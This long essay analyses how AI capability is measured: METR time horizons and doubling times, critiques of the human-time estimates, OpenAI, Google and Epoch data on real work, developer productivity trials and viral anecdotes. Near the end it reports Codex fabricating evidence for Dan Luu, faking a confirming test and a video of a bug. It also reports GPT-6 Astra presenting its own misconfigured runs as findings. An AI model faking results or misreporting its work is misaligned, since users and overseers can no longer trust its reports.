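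The 50% is also easy to misread, because it's an average over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone set the chance of success and each attempt were independent.

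Trying again therefore helps less than you would expect from a 50% success rate. If every task were a coin toss, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. Using GPT-5's three groups and assuming coin tosses only in the mixed group gives 62.5%.

The people in METR's tests are experienced but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code on a small set of real repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes a contractor five hours would therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An employer who reads "five hours" as five hours of an experienced employee's work will expect too much of an agent.

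A model's time horizon also depends on the conditions of the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, using only mathematics problems, measured a horizon of 30 minutes for the model without written reasoning. METR's horizons are for agents with tools.

### From seven months to 89 days

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon has grown exponentially. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

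The researchers trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons changes much less.

The first paper already showed signs that the pace had picked up, since o3 was clearly above the long-term line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record.

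In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 on the old suite, and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, describes the new pace as tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold under the seven-month estimate. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

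Part of the faster pace came from the change in tasks. METR's estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5, released 21 months later, rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite, or one doubling every 5.2 months, and 59 times as long on the new suite, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR moved to new testing software at the same time, but found that this accounted for only a small part of the differences.

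METR thinks the new suite is better overall but says the suite's tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so it measures a slightly different trend. The confidence intervals don't capture this difference well, because they show how the results might vary with a fresh set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

Measuring a model's time horizon accurately requires tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which it succeeds half the time. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, with the longest taking about 30 hours, but strong models soon passed most of these long tasks.

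The formula shows why this causes trouble. Suppose that all 31 long tasks took eight hours and that β stayed at 0.585. A model that solved 80% of them would have a horizon of about 41 hours. Solving about three more tasks, for a total of 90%, would raise the horizon to about 108 hours.

In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This result already made Cotra's January forecast look too low, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she did not take the 12 hours literally. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

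The next model, Claude Mythos 5, was even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its ability quickly, but could not find one. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It judged the results consistent with an improvement roughly on the existing trend, but based that view partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

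Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1, compared with 6 of the 14 in the first version, and used estimates for the rest. Adding tasks made the results more precise by METR's usual measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates that interval as if each task's length were exact, so it leaves out any error in the 26 estimated lengths.

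### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next version. It includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. The new doubling time is 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is longer than any task in the old suite.

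The first published estimate of the doubling time was seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, and Faisal gives the same figure. Four months is closer to what version 1.1 gave for models since 2023, so a reader of either account could conclude that the pace had hardly changed.

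The longer tasks in the new suite raise the limit on what it can measure, but Faisal reports that its human times are still mostly estimates, as they were for the long tasks in version 1.1. The statement about a working week therefore depends on someone's judgement of how long a person would have taken.

METR also tested models on tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, a model had to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

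Models made some progress on the first task. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This doesn't contradict the staff's verdict, because a proposal can be close to acceptable and still not be worth using. But nobody can turn the improvement into a doubling time with so few tasks of this kind and no scale in hours. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI should be seen as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

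The weakness in judgement fits with how much of models' training depends on answers a program can check. It may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree then. METR had seen signs of this weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task.

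By contrast, in an evaluation published on 9 November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task that involves training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

Models can do worse on messy work and still improve at it just as quickly. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in the first suite on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was unfamiliar or its surroundings changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on the messier half than the tasks' length would explain, but they improved at a similar rate on both halves. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so this is weak evidence about work that only people can judge. METR has also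 found that agents' results are substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Companies' data from their own staff also differ widely from METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

### Eighteen months of doubling

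If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/*D*) over eighteen months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it doubles five times, which is a 32-fold increase.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| First version, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 6-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 18-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 71-fold |
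| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| Slow end of the update's interval | 4.9 months | 13-fold |
| Fast end of the update's interval | 2.1 months | 380-fold |

The two ends of the interval for the doubling time differ by a factor of 2.3, but the growth they imply over eighteen months differs by a factor of about 30, because the doubling time is in the exponent. If a model had a horizon of half an hour, its successor eighteen months later would have a horizon of about six and a half hours at the slow end and 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, at the fast end.

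The interval excludes the old doubling time of seven months, so recent progress has very probably been faster than the average since 2019. It includes version 1.1's estimate of 89 days, or about 2.9 months, so the change from 2.9 to 3.6 months doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the chatbots in the strawberry screenshots, in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eighteen months later, in November 2025. On the version 1.1 suite, METR put GPT-4o at about 5 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, a roughly 64-fold increase, or about six doublings.

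This probably overstates the progress of the best models. According to Willison's summary of METR's results, the best models of 2024 could manage tasks of up to 30 minutes, and an increase from 30 minutes to 320 is about 11-fold. The horizons for GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 are also uncertain, with intervals of 3 to 10 minutes and 170 to 729 minutes respectively.

These figures compare only task lengths, so they don't show that models became that many times more capable. The growth also applies to the kind of task METR uses, which a program can usually check.

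### Errors in the human times

If the human times are wrong, the horizons will be wrong too, but the doubling time may not change. METR's formula depends on the ratio of the horizon to the task's length. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and horizons still grow by the same factor from one model to the next.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend depends on METR's treatment of each task's length as an exact number. The new analysis allows for uncertainty from having few attempts at a task, from failed attempts, and from tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

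The horizons themselves changed much more:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

The failed attempts matter because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks in METR's first version. Someone who gives up after six hours might have needed ten, but the average leaves that person out. The task then seems shorter than it is for a typical expert, and the horizon of a model that can do it seems shorter too.

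ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people, the long tasks would seem too short compared with the easy ones. Correcting this would lengthen the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so the estimated rate of progress would be faster. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check. The analysis is one person's work, and AI wrote almost all of the code, though the code is public.

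The estimates could also err in the other direction. If they are twice as long as they should be for the longest tasks but accurate for short ones, the task length measured for the latest models would halve, while GPT-4o's would stay the same. There would then be four doublings over eighteen months instead of five, and the doubling time would be 4.5 months instead of 3.6.

Kwa and colleagues may have seen this kind of distortion when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software projects. The doubling time there was around 70 days, about half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for models from 2024. They suggest that the benchmark's time labels reflect how long a repair would take a project's maintainers, and that the labels may fall furthest short of a contractor's time on the easier repairs. Labeling easy tasks as shorter than they are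 widens the range of task lengths, which makes growth look faster.

Nguyen and Fithian report that experts supplied the times for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1. This may not matter much across the whole range of models, but it matters more for the latest ones, since their horizons depend mostly on the longest tasks.

### When longer does not mean harder

METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calls human time "strongly predictive of model success" and suggests this is because agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

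Later work supports this for METR's tasks as a whole. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results alone, then compared those estimates with the human times. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.3 times as long.

Nguyen and Fithian used version 1.1's 228 tasks to replace METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model.

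Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart. To check their curve, they fitted it to some groups of tasks and tested its predictions on the others. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures, mostly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. GPT-4o, the starting point of the strawberry comparison, is in that group, where a horizon in minutes is least informative.

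The same paper contains a good defence of METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into time. Once rescaled, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's calculation uses a model's results on every task, so the flat stretch has only a limited effect on the model's ranking. The chart may therefore track ability on these tasks very well, even where the labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also say that they don't dispute the exponential growth.

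They are less confident about longer tasks. The nearly straight relationship may not continue beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered. If the curve is flat between one week and one month, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models, and if it is steep, horizons could stall while the models keep improving. METR's November update extends the scale into this range using mostly estimated times.

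In some other fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time had little connection with models' success at understanding videos, and another group's finding that the connection was weak across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Letter counting is the clearest example of this. Counting the r's in "strawberry" takes a person perhaps five seconds. With a horizon of 5 minutes and the β from the worked example, GPT-4o should fail at a five-second task about 3% of the time, but Conde and colleagues found that it miscounted the r's in 15% of English words.

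Tasks that take people a long time can also be easy for an agent that can run Python. Counting every r in a long novel would take a person days, but an agent needs only one line of code. METR's rule against combining small jobs into one long task keeps such tasks out of the suite, since many people could each count a chapter. METR has no similar rule to identify short tasks that are unusually hard for models. It took its shortest tasks from the everyday work of software developers, who rarely have to count letters by eye, and its agents can run code when a task requires it.

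So a model's horizon could grow from minutes to days without any change in how well it counts letters unaided. But small mistakes of this kind can still cause a model to fail at longer tasks. In a sample of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning had caused 6 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 7 of o1's 32. Repeating actions that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. The tasks o1 failed were also harder, so it may have been better than GPT-4 at avoiding arithmetic and reasoning mistakes even though the counts are similar.

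## Evidence from real work

METR needs tasks that it can set up, time and score, which rules out much of what people do for a living. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how agents handle tasks from their own research, and Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's work. The success rates are lower than many readers would expect from METR's chart.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

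OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for March and October.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 (%) | Success in October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
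| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The table depends on estimates of how long a person would need for each task, which determines its row, and whether the agent finished it without help. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have chosen differently in October than in March, whereas every agent in METR's tests attempts the same tasks.

Sorting the tasks by length removes part of this problem. If researchers started delegating longer tasks, that alone would not change the success rate within each row. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Delegating more monitoring would raise the overall rate even if the agents did not improve.

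Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of difficult ones. Its overall success rate is 23% if 5% of the delegated tasks are routine, and 46% if 43% are. A change in which tasks people delegate could therefore produce the whole increase, but it would have to be very large, as the shift from 5% to 43% is here. A smaller shift could still explain part of the increase, and OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

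The tasks could also have become harder. People who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate and hides some of its improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among individual Codex users, the share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. So people do change what they delegate, but this doesn't show whether the tasks within OpenAI's two rows became easier or harder. Running March's agents on October's tasks would show which happened.

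OpenAI also measured how much its researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. These figures measure activity, so they can rise without more work getting done. Running time includes hours when an agent makes no progress, and the dollar figure goes up when a researcher switches to a more expensive model.

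In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. That suggests researchers find agents very useful, but the question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement, and METR found the same weakness in judgement in its own tests of research design. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

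The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, including what people do themselves. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that someone has already chosen to delegate, so a company could score high on that measure and still delegate very little.

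Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, is more cautious. It concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. Models can have a high success rate on individual tasks without speeding up the whole process much, because the parts that people still do can delay the rest.

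### Are METR's hours and OpenAI's hours the same?

Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. To get his factors of 33 and 41, he converts a model's score on Epoch's index into a predicted METR time horizon at 80% success. He then divides this by the length of real task at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time.

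Naam also compares his estimates with the best models available on 1 September 2026. Their index scores imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Those estimates are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same estimates to calculate the factors of 33 and 41, the index scores of the companies' own models convert to horizons of between six and seven hours.

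OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on the 12 minutes. METR's formula needs a single length for each row of the table, so take the geometric mean of its limits, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A curve through the two success rates then gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
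| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's, but the growth rate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months and just outside its interval. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts.

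The 50% and 80% horizons diverge because success, measured in log-odds, rose more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. On a flatter curve, the 80% horizon falls further below the 50% horizon. Here it falls at tasks of a few minutes, and neither row of the table covers tasks that short. The 50% horizon is much closer to the task lengths in the table, so it is more reliable here.

Using the 50% horizon also narrows the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, rather than 33 times.

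METR and OpenAI probably also measure hours differently. METR's times come from people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, the same task would be labeled with a much shorter time. The times for METR's contractors and maintainers differed by a factor of 5 to 18. A difference that large could account for most or all of the gap at 50%, and it would reduce the gap at 80% from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7.

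The remaining differences are harder to quantify. The horizons on METR's side of the comparison are converted from index scores, not measured by METR. One estimate is 26.7 hours at 80% success, though METR considered its old suite unreliable above 16 hours even at 50%. Success is also defined differently, since a program usually scores METR's tasks, while OpenAI counts whether the agent finished without human intervention. A researcher might step in on a task the agent could have finished, because it was slow or the plan had changed.

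Naam takes up three objections from critics in an addendum:

- Epoch's index might not be the ideal measure.
- Anthropic might simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.
- Some of the tasks might be impossible.

Anthropic's lead could help explain the factors of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company. It can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's model with its own index score.

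Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to find a bug in the wrong program. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's table were impossible as assigned, the same calculation on the other 85% would give an 80% horizon of 34 minutes in October instead of 16. This would remove only about half of the gap.

So the comparison is a poor test of whether METR's trend is right about METR's tasks, but it shows the risk of using the chart to decide what to delegate. A manager who sees a horizon of six hours at 80% success might expect an agent to complete four out of five six-hour jobs, but OpenAI's agents complete about one in three of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Naam doesn't blame METR for this. He thinks the need for automatic scoring pushes all benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and he credits METR with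 trying to correct it.

### Epoch's staff grade the models

OpenAI and Google sell the models they report figures for. Epoch AI, which sells no models, tested other companies' models on work that its own employees do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of tests. The tasks fall into five categories and include graphic design, planning research projects and running a pilot experiment. The models have to gather context and use tools, much as an employee would.

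Each task has a rubric, a checklist of what Epoch would require if a person had done the work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. On every task, the models' work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it.

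A missed requirement can lead readers to a false conclusion even if the rest of the work is good. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

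*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

This standard is strict. A draft that fails because it meets only two thirds of the requirements may still save an employee hours, or it may waste time if the mistakes are hard to find. The rubric does not measure these effects. The set of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now automates part of that step in its daily work. When a test drops tasks that models have mastered, its average score will rise more slowly than their ability to do the original set.

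A reader of the October results pointed out a similar pattern on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects. In the reader's figures, the best agent could automate 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, could automate 1.7%. Those percentages are too old to describe the models Epoch tested, but the reasons for failure are more informative. In 46% of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in another 36%, files were incomplete or malformed.

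### Trials with and without AI

OpenAI's data and Epoch's test don't show how long people would have taken to do the same work without AI, but a randomized trial can. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they were planning to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval was 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been very small. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, when Claude Code had only just come out.

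METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18 | −38 to +9 |
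| Late 2025, new developers | −4 | −15 to +9 |

For the returning developers, a 19% slowdown seems to have become an 18% speedup in less than a year. But this group has only ten people, and both later confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The larger problem was that AI had become too popular to study this way. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty.

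A few tasks like that can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each by hand, and AI shortens each by 5%. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to about 36, a 35% saving. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the saving measured in the trial is only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds for these developers. It had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made them less willing to do tedious work for the study. Once in the trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

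Timing also became unreliable. A developer might start an agent on one task, spend an hour on something else and then take five minutes to check the agent's work. The first task could count as taking 65 minutes or five. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives two reasons why the method no longer works, this unreliable timing and the missing developers and tasks. The report also states that recent models "cause material acceleration", a firmer conclusion than the intervals in the table support. METR bases it partly on conversations with the developers.

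*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to estimate how much selection could matter. It gives speedups of 5% to 25% for different kinds of tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall. Adjusting for both tasks and developers brings the overall speedup to 20%. The analyst deliberately chose values that lean towards large effects and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Even 20% is far below the speedups some developers report for themselves, and METR's first trial had already shown that such reports can be quite unreliable.

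METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would no longer come from their own work. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would also remove the choice of tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would risk joining. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

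In May 2026, METR (2026) described a survey that asks people separately how much AI has increased their speed and how much it has increased the value of what they produce. The two can differ because people with agents take on different work. For example, a developer may use AI to build a small tool that would never have been worth a day's effort by hand. Counting this as a day saved would exaggerate the benefit, but counting only tasks the developer would have done anyway would miss it entirely. METR considers surveys flawed because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions, but sees them as a cheap way to supplement other evidence.

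### Programmers' own accounts

Programmers who write about their work often try each new model on the kind of problem they actually have. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes three times when his sense of what models could do changed:

- In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model with which Claude Code usually got his everyday coding problems right. Before that, he had needed to correct it so often that it wasn't clearly saving him time.
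- In June and July 2026, Claude Fable 5 could work through a problem by brute force if he gave it a goal and the necessary tools. He later gave two newer models five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.
- In September and October 2026, models became good at 3D modelling and game design. He had told an audience in September that designing a fun game was still a job for people. Soon afterwards he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game a lot more fun, and after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing by the model he found the game deeply entertaining.

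He hasn't decided whether Claude Fable 5.2 marks a fourth.

Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes the November 2025 models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line". A gradual gain can feel sudden when it crosses such a line, so his three turning points in a year need not be three sudden jumps in ability. They mark when models became useful to him, and someone with harder problems or less patience for mistakes would have reached them later.

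The accounts cover abilities that the main benchmarks leave out, such as making a game more enjoyable, which neither METR's tasks nor Epoch's index measures. Willison also reports failures, which make the later success easier to interpret. In August he had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist, which played very poorly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's version became dull after 90 seconds. But the successful game in October was a different one, and he had directly asked for more fun, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model. He was also the only person who judged the games.

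Anyone can check some of his evidence. In three weeks with Fable 5.2, he released three versions of Datasette, his tool for exploring data, and five of another program called LLM. The list of changes and the code are public, but the list doesn't show how much he would have finished without AI or whether the new features will cause trouble later.

Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from 2025 that is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Luu, a programmer, asked Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that could not have caused it, then a more plausible one, and reported that it had written a test confirming the answer. When Luu asked for proof, Codex made a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the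 bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the result.

The next change Codex named was the right one. Luu calls the episode "a huge time saver" despite the fabrications, and he began to use agents much more. The task would still count as a failure by OpenAI's measure, because a person had to reject the agent's wrong answers. The time saved depended on Luu's suspicion, since a programmer who accepted the video would have blamed the wrong change and perhaps spent days trying to fix it.

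Luu now has a system at work that turns customers' complaints into proposed bug fixes. A person reviews every fix, and so far reviewers haven't found any for nonexistent bugs, though colleagues sometimes disagree about the best solution. Luu thinks software overall has become worse even as testing it has become easier, so one careful programmer's good results don't show what happens when many less careful programmers use the same tools.

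A report of a much larger project would leave similar questions unanswered. Suppose a programmer writes that agents moved a program of half a million lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This kind of project, called a port, suits agents unusually well because they can check the new program by running both versions and comparing the results. They would have no such comparison if they were designing a program of that size from scratch. The report would show that a port this large is possible, but estimating how often such projects succeed would also require counting the ones people abandoned. A trial like METR's would probably include no projects this large, since few developers would submit one if they had a 50% chance of having to do it by hand.

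## How much weight an anecdote deserves

Like the report of a successful port, a screenshot of one miscounted word is incomplete, because it leaves out the words that the chatbot counted correctly. Most such anecdotes are true, but a reader can't tell how many other results they leave out.

### From thousands of prompts to one clip

In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered three, spelled the word correctly with all four e's, and repeated "three" each time Husk corrected it. The clip went viral among people who follow AI.

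A video of a chatbot counting correctly would not have spread. Many people ask chatbots odd questions. Those who get a sensible answer move on, but those who get a ridiculous one may post it, and readers share the most ridiculous posts. Once people know of a weakness, they also try similar questions. A commenter on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (December 2024) pointed out that users can keep probing a weak spot and get sillier and sillier answers.

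Suppose people try 10,000 different prompts, and the model has the same small chance *p* of failing on each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000

| Failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 prompts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1% | 100 | practically 100% |

A model with a failure rate of 0.1% is ten times worse than one with a rate of 0.01%, but over 10,000 prompts, either is likely to produce an embarrassing screenshot. If someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be either model, learning that at least one of the 10,000 prompts failed should raise their estimate of the chance that it is the worse one from 50% to 61%. If they instead type a single prompt, chosen at random, and it fails, their estimate should rise to 91%. The two failures may look identical on a screen,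 but the first is weaker evidence because it took up to 10,000 tries to find.

If all 10,000 prompts succeeded, the model is almost certainly the better one, because the worse model has less than one chance in 20,000 of doing so, but nobody posts that kind of news. The number of separate failures would also help, since the worse model should produce about ten and the better one about one. However, a thousand people sharing the same clip can easily look like a thousand failures.

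Real prompts aren't independent, and people concentrate on known weak spots. Even a good model will therefore produce more failures than the table suggests.

### Impressive results spread the same way

The same formula applies to successes. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once if it tries 10,000 times, and people will hear about that success rather than the failures.

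In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI and unsolved problems that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the lecture and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complained that announcements often leave out the cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, and how much of the solution had already appeared in print.

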